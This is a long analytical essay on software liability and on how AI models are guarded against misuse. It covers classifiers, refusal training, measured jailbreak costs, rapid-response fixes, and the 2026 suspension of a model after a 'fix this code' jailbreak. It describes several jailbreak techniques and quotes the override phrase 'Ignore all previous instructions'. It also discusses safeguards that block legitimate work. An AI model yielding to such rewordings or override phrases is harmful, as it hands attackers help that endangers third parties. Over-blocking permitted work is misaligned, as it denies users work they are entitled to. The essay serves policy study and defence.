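A software license can exclude some kinds of liability, but not every kind. After CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024, Delta Air Lines sued for losses it estimated at about $500 million. CrowdStrike said its contract capped its liability at a few million dollars. In May 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta pursue a gross negligence claim, partly because CrowdStrike had allegedly not tested the update on even one computer.

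### The argument over liability

Bruce Schneier, a security writer, has argued for more than twenty years that software will improve only when vendors pay for the damage their flaws cause. Vendors, unlike customers, know the code, can fix it once for everyone, and can insure themselves and add the premium to the price.

Alan Cox, a leading Linux developer, told a House of Lords inquiry in 2007 that neither commercial nor open-source developers should be liable. He argued that a vendor can't predict how its program will interact with everyone else's, so a liable vendor would sensibly forbid customers from installing other companies' software. That would harm innovation more than most security flaws do. Open-source authors often have no contract with their users and no income from them, and many would probably stop publishing if they were liable. Jerry Fishenden of Microsoft told the same inquiry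 that people tend not to blame the makers of locks and windows for burglaries.

Fishenden's comparison is weaker than it looks, because a lock-maker who gave every lock the same key would get some of the blame. The makers of the cameras that Mirai infected did in effect the same thing. Cox's objection is stronger, but it applies mainly to unlimited liability for every bug.

Most serious proposals are narrower. Dan Geer, a security researcher, suggested in 2014 that vendors could choose to give customers the source code and let them remove any part they didn't want, in which case they would owe at most a refund. Otherwise they would pay for the harm their software caused in normal use. Jim Dempsey, a lawyer, proposed in 2024 to make vendors liable for a short list of inexcusable flaws, such as built-in passwords, and to protect those who followed good development practices from most other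 claims. Such a safe harbor makes the cost of compliance predictable. But companies may do the paperwork and still ship insecure products, so how well the rule works depends heavily on which flaws are on the list.

### The United States: from liability to coordination

The Biden administration adopted much of this in its March 2023 cybersecurity strategy. It proposed a law to stop powerful vendors from disclaiming all liability, but Congress never passed one. The proposal included a safe harbor for vendors that develop software securely, and it exempted volunteers from liability when their code ends up in a commercial product.

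CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, tried persuasion through a voluntary secure-by-design pledge. In May 2024, 68 companies signed it, and the number later passed 250. They promised to work for a year towards seven goals, including wider use of multi-factor login, fewer default passwords and the removal of whole classes of flaws. The pledge had no penalties, and companies measured their own progress. Amazon reported that more than 750,000 of its cloud customers added multi-factor login to their most powerful accounts between April and October 2024. This improved security, but Amazon had announced the requirement in October 2023, before the pledge existed. Fortinet and Ivanti also signed, and attackers continued to exploit serious flaws in their products.

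Washington then retreated from mandatory rules. In January 2025, President Biden ordered the government's software suppliers to submit evidence of secure development for CISA to check. President Trump cancelled that requirement in June. In January 2026, the White House budget office also dropped the standard form on which suppliers had to vouch for their practices, and let each agency decide what to ask for. The government can still sue a supplier that misleads it. Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million in July 2025 to settle allegations that it had sold agencies machines with known security weaknesses.

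Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury and other agencies 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. The clearinghouse would coordinate scanning, confirm flaws and help distribute patches, in voluntary cooperation with industry. Trump had postponed the signing in May after technology executives reportedly objected to an earlier draft. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the final version as narrower.

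The clearinghouse opened in July as Gold Eagle. In its announcement, the White House (2026) promised patching at a speed and scale "never seen before", but gave no figures. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), it mainly coordinates and doesn't order anyone to fix vulnerabilities. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts found the promises overblown but thought it could help organisations decide what to patch first. That would be useful, because IT departments have far more fixes to sort through than they did a year ago. But Gold Eagle doesn't change who pays when a vendor ships an insecure product.

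### The European Union: duties and fines

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that they know attackers are exploiting, and any severe security incident.

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
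|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours |
| Fuller notice | Within 72 hours, with any steps users can take | Within 72 hours, with a first assessment |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | Within a month of the 72-hour notice |

Manufacturers must also warn affected users. The number of reports should be manageable even for large companies, since attackers are known to exploit only a small share of the flaws that vendors fix. The reporting duty also covers old products and, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, continues after the manufacturer stops supporting them. Dozens of security experts warned in 2023 that the reports would give governments, and anyone who hacked those governments, a list of unpatched flaws. The final act lets authorities delay sharing a report in exceptional cases,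 which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Most other duties begin on December 11, 2027. New products must then go on sale with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. Where applicable, automatic security updates must be on by default. Manufacturers must provide updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Products already on the market are exempt from these duties unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them.

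The maximum fine for breaking the main rules is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €600 million, so a company with €100 billion could owe up to €2.5 billion. But the article on fines isn't among the parts of the act that apply early, so a manufacturer that fails to report before December 2027 may escape a fine under the act.

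The act deals with Cox's worry about open source by covering only commercially supplied software. A volunteer like Lasse Collin, who maintained xz, has no duties under it, but a company that sells a product containing xz does. Foundations that support open-source projects have lighter duties and face no fines. Anderson's worry about evaluators remains, because most manufacturers can assess their own products and the rest will generally pay an outside assessor.

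Industry groups have asked for a postponement, and the detailed technical standards are late. cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026) reports a proposed two-month extension for the standards due in 2026. The extension wouldn't change the act's dates. In August, the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* timeline still listed December 11, 2027 as the date of full application.

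Unlike fines, the revised Product Liability Directive compensates victims. It covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software as a product, whether people download it or use it online. Someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and no license can take away the right to claim. Missing security updates can make a product defective, and the manufacturer is no less liable if a hacker also contributed to the harm. If the technology makes it too hard to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court can presume it.

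Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for injury, damage to property or the loss of personal data. It would therefore not have helped Mortenson, Delta or the companies that the SolarWinds attackers broke into.

### Who caused the past improvement?

Liability law contributed little to the improvement, since software vendors faced so little liability. Other laws had modest effects. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues estimated in 2011 that US state laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches had reduced the resulting identity theft by about 6%. Private contracts did more to shift losses. In October 2015, card networks made US shops liable for some counterfeit-card fraud if they hadn't installed chip readers. Visa later reported that such fraud had fallen by about three-quarters at shops with chip readers, although some fraud moved online.

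Large buyers helped when they could credibly threaten to leave. In September 2001, after two worms hit Microsoft's web server, the research firm Gartner advised affected companies to look for alternatives. Gates wrote his memo on security four months later. The US Air Force then used its purchasing power to get Windows in a standard secure configuration for around half a million computers. But demand from the Defense Department, the main customer for A1 systems, hadn't been enough to sustain that market.

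A few platform owners probably deserve most of the credit for better security. Automatic updates, site isolation, memory tagging and the move to Rust in Android all came from Microsoft, Google or Apple, and no law required them. These companies bear more of the losses from flaws in their own software than most vendors do. Google makes money when people trust the web, and attackers had stolen from Google directly. Apple sells expensive phones partly on their security. Each company could spread the cost of a fix over a billion or more devices. Makers of cheap cameras and routers have neither these incentives nor this scale, and their products have improved much less, so the Cyber Resilience Act may matter most for them.

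### Who pays when someone misuses an AI model?

If a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss. The developer may suffer bad publicity, but its contract is with the criminal, not the hospital. This is the problem Varian described, and it is harder to fix than a market for lemons, in which customers would pay for secure software if they could recognise it. An AI developer's customers gain almost nothing from safeguards that protect strangers, and those safeguards sometimes block legitimate requests, so better information for buyers would not help much.

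Liability could correct this, but only up to what the developer can pay. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $20 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. It would save society an average of $200 million a year, but a developer with only $2 billion to lose would save $20 million, less than its cost. The developer would have no financial reason to add the safeguard even if courts held it fully liable. Compulsory insurance or rules that apply before any harm occurs would work better in such cases.

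The EU's AI Act comes closest to such rules. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them against attack, assess and reduce risks such as helping people make biological weapons, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Cyber Resilience Act adds less because it protects a product and its users from attackers and is not meant to stop users from attacking others.

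California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents to the state. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that counts as large under the law. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have let the state sue developers who caused mass harm by failing to take reasonable care, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's similar RAISE Act doesn't take effect until 2027.

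Federal policy mostly targets people who misuse AI models. Trump's June order tells prosecutors to prioritize crimes committed with AI. Developers can choose to give the government early access to their most capable models, and the order rules out using this scheme to create a mandatory license. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked in October for mandatory safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

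Victims can also sue under ordinary law, but their prospects are uncertain. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims go ahead against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a teenage user. A person attacked by someone using an AI model has a harder case, because courts often treat a deliberate crime as the cause of the harm unless the defendant could have foreseen it. AI companies publish tests of how much their models could help attackers. These tests may make misuse easier to call foreseeable, which could discourage companies from publishing them.

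Europe's new directive covers AI systems, but its preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. If someone poisons a person using instructions from a jailbroken model, a court will have to decide whether a defective product or information caused the harm. The victim would also have to answer the argument that the poisoner could have found the same instructions in a library.

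## The layers that guard AI models against misuse

The developer of an AI model has several chances to prevent an AI-assisted crime. The best-protected models are closed, meaning they run on the developer's servers and customers reach them over the internet. This lets the developer check every request and answer, which isn't possible with an open-weight model that people download and run themselves.

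Suppose an attacker asks Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, to write an exploit for a recently disclosed flaw in a hospital's remote-access software.

### One request, layer by layer

Anthropic first checks which account a request comes from and what that account may use. It offers the same model under two names. Anyone can use Fable 5, which has the full safeguards. Mythos 5 has the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and at launch Anthropic gave it only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies. OpenAI also reserves unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models for vetted researchers and partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

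An account reveals little about the person using it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the US government barred foreign nationals from both models on June 12, the company had no reliable way to identify them, so it suspended the models for everyone until the end of the month. Vetting is more practical for a few known organisations, but it shuts out honest researchers who haven't been vetted, and it can't stop a thief who has a vetted customer's password.

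The hospital attacker has an ordinary account, so the request goes to a safety classifier. This separate AI system reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Anthropic trains its cybersecurity classifiers to distinguish four categories of use. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, are dangerous but also part of a professional tester's daily work. Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other models could find, and benign uses include debugging and installing patches.

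The attacker's request is a high-risk dual use, which Fable 5's classifiers should block. But a tester hired by the hospital might send the same words. Anthropic acknowledges that the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorization, and the text of a request can't establish either. "Harmful" has no exact definition that a machine could enforce the way an operating system enforces a rule about who may read a file.

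When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system notifies the user and passes the request to a weaker model, originally Claude Opus 4.8. Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and let harmful ones through. They are also smaller than the model they guard, so they may miss a meaning that the larger model would detect.

If the request gets past the classifier, the model itself may still refuse. During training, developers reward the model for declining dangerous requests and helping with legitimate ones, and it learns to treat new requests similarly. The model can take the whole conversation into account, but training gives it a tendency to refuse rather than a fixed rule, so it may refuse a harmless question that sounds alarming or answer a harmful one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) mentions malicious requests that models answered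 without any jailbreak.

Classifiers then check the answer, because an innocent-sounding request can still produce a recognisable exploit. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) also recommends monitoring the model's hidden reasoning and the signals inside its network. An attacker can disguise the text of a request or answer, but it is often harder to disguise the model's internal representation of what the text means.

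Anthropic also keeps all Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days, including that of business customers, and searches it for misuse. The search can expose an attack spread over many requests that each look harmless. But it happens after the model has answered, and it has the same base-rate problem as intrusion detection. Thirty days is also short enough that an attacker who works slowly may never have enough suspicious requests on record at one time. Keeping the records longer would further reduce customers' privacy.

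If the analysts decide that the hospital attacker is misusing the service, they can close the account, but the attacker may come back under another name. The analysts will also sometimes ban an honest tester by mistake.

| Layer | Nearest counterpart in computer security | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks and tiers | Logins and security clearances | A clearance covers particular files, while a tier opens up a whole field of knowledge |
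| Refusal training | A program's own checks on its input | Nobody can find the check in the code and read it |
| Safety classifiers | A reference monitor | There is no list of permissions to compare a request with |
| Analysis of stored traffic | Intrusion detection | The suspect is a customer using the service in the normal way |
| Account bans | Cancelling stolen passwords | The attacker can keep using the answers |

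A classifier resembles a reference monitor in that it is separate from the model and can check every request. But Anderson's panel also required the monitor to be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. A classifier is a neural network that nobody knows how to verify, and an attacker can influence its decision through the wording of the request. Anthropic therefore relies on defense in depth, which helps only if the layers don't all fail on the same request.

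### Where to set the threshold

A classifier typically gives each request a score for how likely it is to be harmful, and the developer chooses the score above which to block. Suppose that 100 of a million requests are harmful and that the classifier performs as follows. (The numbers are invented.)

| Block scores above | Harmful requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 30 | 1,000 |
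| 60 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 30 | 2 | 50,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 60 stops 20 more harmful requests but also blocks 9,000 more legitimate ones, or 450 for each harmful request stopped. Lowering it again to 30 stops only eight more harmful requests and blocks another 5,000 legitimate ones for each. Blocking that many legitimate requests would be absurd for preventing spam but may be reasonable for preventing a biological weapon.

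A developer using classifiers to block misuse can tolerate far more false alarms than a company can in intrusion detection, because an analyst has to investigate each intrusion alarm, whereas a classifier blocks a request without taking up staff time. The false alarms instead burden customers, whose legitimate requests are blocked.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these the "safety margin". It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, the classifiers intervened in under 5% of sessions. Few of Anthropic's customers are likely to be criminals, so nearly all of those sessions must have belonged to legitimate users. Anthropic acknowledged that many users complained the blocking was too broad.

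The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. If a jailbreak lowers the score of a harmful request from 95 to 80, the request gets past a threshold of 90 but not one of 60. A weak jailbreak may therefore unlock only the harmless requests just above the threshold. Anthropic says this happened when Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws, the jailbreak that led to the June export controls. Several less capable models could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but comparing the output with that of weaker models is a sensible way to judge how much a jailbreak matters.

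Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, whereas a better classifier can reduce both. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, partly because dangerous and beneficial research can look alike. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff then rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts for comments and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Anthropic says it still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, a much vaguer claim than the 85% figure. In August, Fable 5 was still unusable for professional drug development.

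The blocking measurably lowers performance even outside the restricted fields. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, notes that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The two are the same model and the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity, so the classifiers were stopping ordinary work. paddo also reports that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests happened on the weaker fallback model. This is partly intended, since a weaker model can do less damage, but it also means that the safeguards pass suspicious requests to a model that is easier to break.

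### How long a jailbreak takes

A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of forbidden requests. It is more dangerous than a narrow one because an attacker usually needs help with many steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find one.

In its December 2025 report, the Institute compared two systems released six months apart. An expert using a publicly known weakness needed ten minutes to get the first system to answer requests about biological misuse. With the second, the expert had to develop a new jailbreak, which took over seven hours, about 40 times as long. A novice would probably have needed far longer. But the Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and the jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards.

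Two systems don't establish a trend, and biological misuse is among the fields that companies defend best. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Institute researcher Davies (2025) gives jailbreak times of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. More capable models weren't necessarily harder to jailbreak. Scores on a standard capability test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The Institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into their defenses.

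Seven hours is also very little by the standards of computer security. Dolan-Gavitt estimates that before language models, a full Chrome exploit chain took at least 500 times as long. The comparison is a little unfair, because a Chrome chain gives the attacker control of a computer, while a jailbreak gives them help with an attack they still have to carry out.

Fable 5 seems to be much harder to jailbreak than the systems in that report. Outsiders in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours attacking its classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, though the Institute made progress towards one in a brief test before launch. Anthropic concluded that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible. The 1,000 hours aren't comparable with the earlier seven, since the testers had different skills and were mostly attacking different safeguards. As with Anderson's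 tiger teams, a failure to break in does little to prove that a system is secure.

### The FAR.AI test

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran the same attacks on several companies' models in June and July 2026. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. They chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. They also wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Running every attack on every request would have been too expensive, so they narrowed the attacks down for each model and field:

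1. They tried all 1,500 attacks on eight requests and kept those that worked on at least half.
2. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests and again kept those that worked on at least half.
3. They tried the survivors on all 72 requests, and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75%.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
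|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The $14,000 is only a minimum. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than three in 1,000 would work, because if three in 1,000 did, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. The minimum therefore depends on how many attacks the testers tried. If they had tried ten times as many and still found nothing, it would have been about ten times higher, even though the model was the same.

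Timm and colleagues also left out adaptive attacks, which use the model's responses to improve the next attempt. These were too expensive to run on this scale, but they can be particularly effective against well-defended models. The test is therefore a good guide to what an attacker can do with public methods and a small budget, but not to what a skilled and patient one can do to Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The dollar figures also assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software.

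The automated grading was another weakness, because it missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks among 600 responses that people checked. At that rate, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69% on average, below the 75% cut-off. The true counts are therefore probably higher, but the differences are so large that the ranking is unlikely to change.

Grok's results show that a model's resistance to misuse depends heavily on what its company chooses to defend. The tester had ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none worked on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 was about as easy to jailbreak as Grok 4.3, or easier.

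Later results are less detailed. F5 (2026), a security vendor, also put Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last among the models it added to its ranking in August. Anthropic reported in September that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Grok 4.7, a more recent version, has done much better than Grok 4.5, coming third in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. That ranking uses different tests from FAR.AI's, which Grok 4.7 might still fail, but a poorly defended provider can evidently improve within a few months.

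### Attackers can choose their model

An attacker who wants to break into a particular hospital has to defeat that hospital's software, so a hospital that patches quickly is safer even if others don't. Misuse safeguards on AI models don't give the people who pay for them this kind of protection. The attacker can use any model that is good enough, and the hospital can't control which one, so it is in the same position as the websites that Mirai attacked.

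An attacker's cost therefore depends on which sufficiently capable model is cheapest to jailbreak. According to FAR.AI's figures, an attacker who needs only Grok 4.5's capabilities would pay about $58 for a universal jailbreak. That cost wouldn't change if Anthropic made Fable 5 a hundred times harder to break. If Grok became as secure as Fable, the attacker would switch to Gemini and pay $278. Both Grok and Gemini would have to improve before the cost reached thousands of dollars.

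Terrorists are already trying to get past safeguards. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, training one another to jailbreak models. Such people are unlikely to give up after one refusal, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) suggests that an attacker who tries several models may attract enough attention to be caught. Each developer sees only the requests sent to its own models, so detection would work much better if companies shared information about the accounts they ban.

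Strong safeguards on one model are useful when that model can do things others can't. In June, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model. An attacker who needed that extra ability couldn't get it from Grok, so the safeguards on Fable 5 still mattered. The protection lasts until a poorly defended model catches up. The UK AI Security Institute calls this interval an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can use the new capability to prepare. Project Glasswing relied on the same idea.

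FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard that would require models to resist common types of public jailbreak. Timm and colleagues argue that any major developer could meet it, because the necessary defenses are publicly described and competitors already use them. But the best-defended companies had spent more than a year building theirs, so the others may need pressure to catch up. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard for the models they buy, much as the US Air Force did with Windows. That would influence only companies that want government contracts.

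## Reporting and repairing jailbreaks

A developer who wants stronger safeguards has to learn about jailbreaks and repair them, as a software company does with bugs, but the repair is less precise. Cohttp's flaw came from doing two steps in the wrong order. Once a programmer swaps them, an encoded slash no longer gets anyone out of the permitted folder. With a jailbreak, there is usually no faulty line of code to correct. The developer collects examples, trains a safety classifier to block them and hopes it learns the general pattern. The classifier may learn a pattern so narrow that it misses a slightly different version, or so broad that it blocks innocent requests.

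Software patches can also be too narrow. Google's Project Zero counted 18 zero-days that attackers had used in the first half of 2022, and at least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. But a programmer who understands a bug can often fix its cause, and nobody can yet do that reliably for a jailbreak.

### The bandaid criticism

Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* that developers patch jailbreaks "with bandaids" that stop one method and leave similar ones open. In one of their examples, GPT-4o refused a question in Japanese about breaking a car, but answered when the question ended with a request to reply in English. They suspect the model's safety training covered each language separately but not the combination.

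Williams-King and colleagues compare jailbreaks to memory corruption, in which a program treats an attacker's data as instructions. A language model receives the developer's rules and the user's text as one stream of words, so the user's text can override the rules. The phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" worked against OpenAI's models for 22 months. Programmers can avoid most memory corruption by switching to a memory-safe language, and the researchers predict that attacks on AI models will keep succeeding until developers find a similarly basic change in design.

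In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave a related warning about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI model reads. ADS's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* (2025) explains that programmers can protect a database by keeping commands separate from data, but that language models can't reliably tell the two apart.

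However, separating them would solve only part of the misuse problem, because the model still could not reliably distinguish a professional tester's request from a criminal's.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. The proof doesn't establish how long an attacker will need to find a prompt that works. That time can grow a great deal, as it did between the two systems the UK AI Security Institute compared. Williams-King and colleagues were right that people would keep finding jailbreaks, but their forecast misses this kind of progress. They are similarly pessimistic about C and C++, where they say decades of defensive research achieved little, although exploit mitigations have made many attacks much harder.

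### Training a defense on a few attacks

Xander Davies of the AI Security Institute said in *Safeguards in 2025+* that preventing jailbreaks forever is probably too hard, and that finding and fixing them quickly looks more tractable. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this could work, using six jailbreak strategies against three language models, each guarded by a classifier that read the user's input.

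1. They let the defense see one successful example of each strategy.
2. A language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, asking for different harmful things.
3. They retrained the classifier on the examples, the imitations and some harmless requests.
4. They attacked again, first with the same strategies and then with variants the defense had not seen. For instance, they trained it on requests in simple ciphers and tested it on Morse code.

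The retrained classifier cut the success rate of the original strategies by 99.6% and of the unseen variants by 93.6%. Most of the benefit came from the imitations. When it was trained without them, about 12% of all attacks still worked, compared with 1.3% with the full set. Peng and colleagues also tried a more superficial fix, a filter that looked for telltale patterns in the text. It worked well against the original strategies but much less well against the variants.

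These are good results for so few examples, but an attacker can try more than once. Suppose a variant used to work 60% of the time. A fifteenfold reduction would lower that to 4%, and an attacker would then have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 17 independent attempts, though the developer could notice any of them.

The method added few false alarms in testing, but the test was fairly easy. The harmless requests came from ordinary chatbot conversations, which seldom look like attacks. A classifier for cybersecurity has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones that may be almost identical. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that the method depends on noticing a jailbreak soon, and that it may be inadequate where a single answer can do serious damage.

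AI companies have a clear advantage in delivering fixes. Software patches can take weeks or months to reach everyone, but when the developer of a hosted model updates a classifier on its own servers, everyone gets the new version at once. The update also reveals less to attackers than a software patch does. They can see that a jailbreak has stopped working, but they can't compare the old and new classifiers to find out why. However, a bad update, such as a classifier that blocks too much, also reaches every customer at once.

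### How "fix this code" took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Davies posted the same day that his team had, within hours, developed a jailbreak that got malicious answers to single questions. But Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, made the finding that led to the suspension. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called Trump administration officials on Thursday night about a jailbreak its researchers had found, and that at least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning.

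On Friday, officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government then gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*, reports that the Commerce Department finally used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

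Anthropic had asked Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounties, to review Amazon's paper. Her account, in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, makes the jailbreak sound very simple. The researchers asked Fable 5 to review code for security issues, using open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. It refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. After several manual steps, they had scripts for testing the fixes. Such a test may have to trigger the flaw in the old version, as an exploit does. Anthropic acknowledges that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

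The government had some reason to worry. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release without safeguards. A trivial change of wording had got past those safeguards. An official told Axios that the administration didn't regard other models as national security threats because none had reached Mythos's level. Another source complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the company had dismissed the jailbreak as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access.

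Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It reran the tests on eight other models, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that recalling models over such findings would essentially stop every leading developer from releasing new ones. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

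Anthropic's retests show that what Amazon obtained was harmless, but they are weaker evidence about what else someone could obtain with the same wording. Weaker models could find the flaws in Amazon's sample, so the sample couldn't show whether "fix this code" would also get Mythos to use the abilities that only it had. Trying the same request on code with flaws that were much harder to find would have been more informative.

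Moussouris denied that there had been a bypass, arguing that defenders need a model that can find a bug, fix it and test the fix. She thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk (Fortune, 2026). According to Techzine, more than a hundred security experts called on the government to rescind the controls. Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reviewer, but she also sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, the agency she was criticising.

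She also argued that nobody could meaningfully fix this behavior without making the model worse for defense. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. But it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so Moussouris was largely right about the tradeoff. Even at launch, Understanding AI wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* that the model's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model.

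The 99% figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. If the classifier generalizes as the one in Peng and colleagues' experiment did, close variants will get through more often. Anthropic says government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed both were extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were already that strong, the repair probably reduced the overall risk only slightly.

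On June 26 the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. In a letter described in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the Commerce Secretary stated that Anthropic had agreed to collaborate on future releases and to notify the government of malicious activity. In late June, OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. One person familiar with the Fable episode told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime", despite the assurance about licenses in President Trump's June order.

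### How bad is a given jailbreak?

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe the severity of what Amazon had found. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. If the answer is "no further", the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest rating.
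- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets full marks.

The sum determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the result if it seems to understate the danger, but can't lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples: a public prompt that turns off a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and getting a model to reproduce a standard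 tutorial example is CJS-0.

Another example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging library that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it just before then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. If a jailbroken model found it today, the jailbreak would be CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw. By the same reasoning, if Anthropic's retests are right, Amazon's technique is CJS-0, however easy it was to use.

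Anthropic modelled the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard severity score for software flaws since 2005. They treat Log4Shell very differently:

| | CVSS base score | Cyber Jailbreak Severity |
|---|---|---|
| What it rates | A flaw in a product | A way past a model's safeguards |
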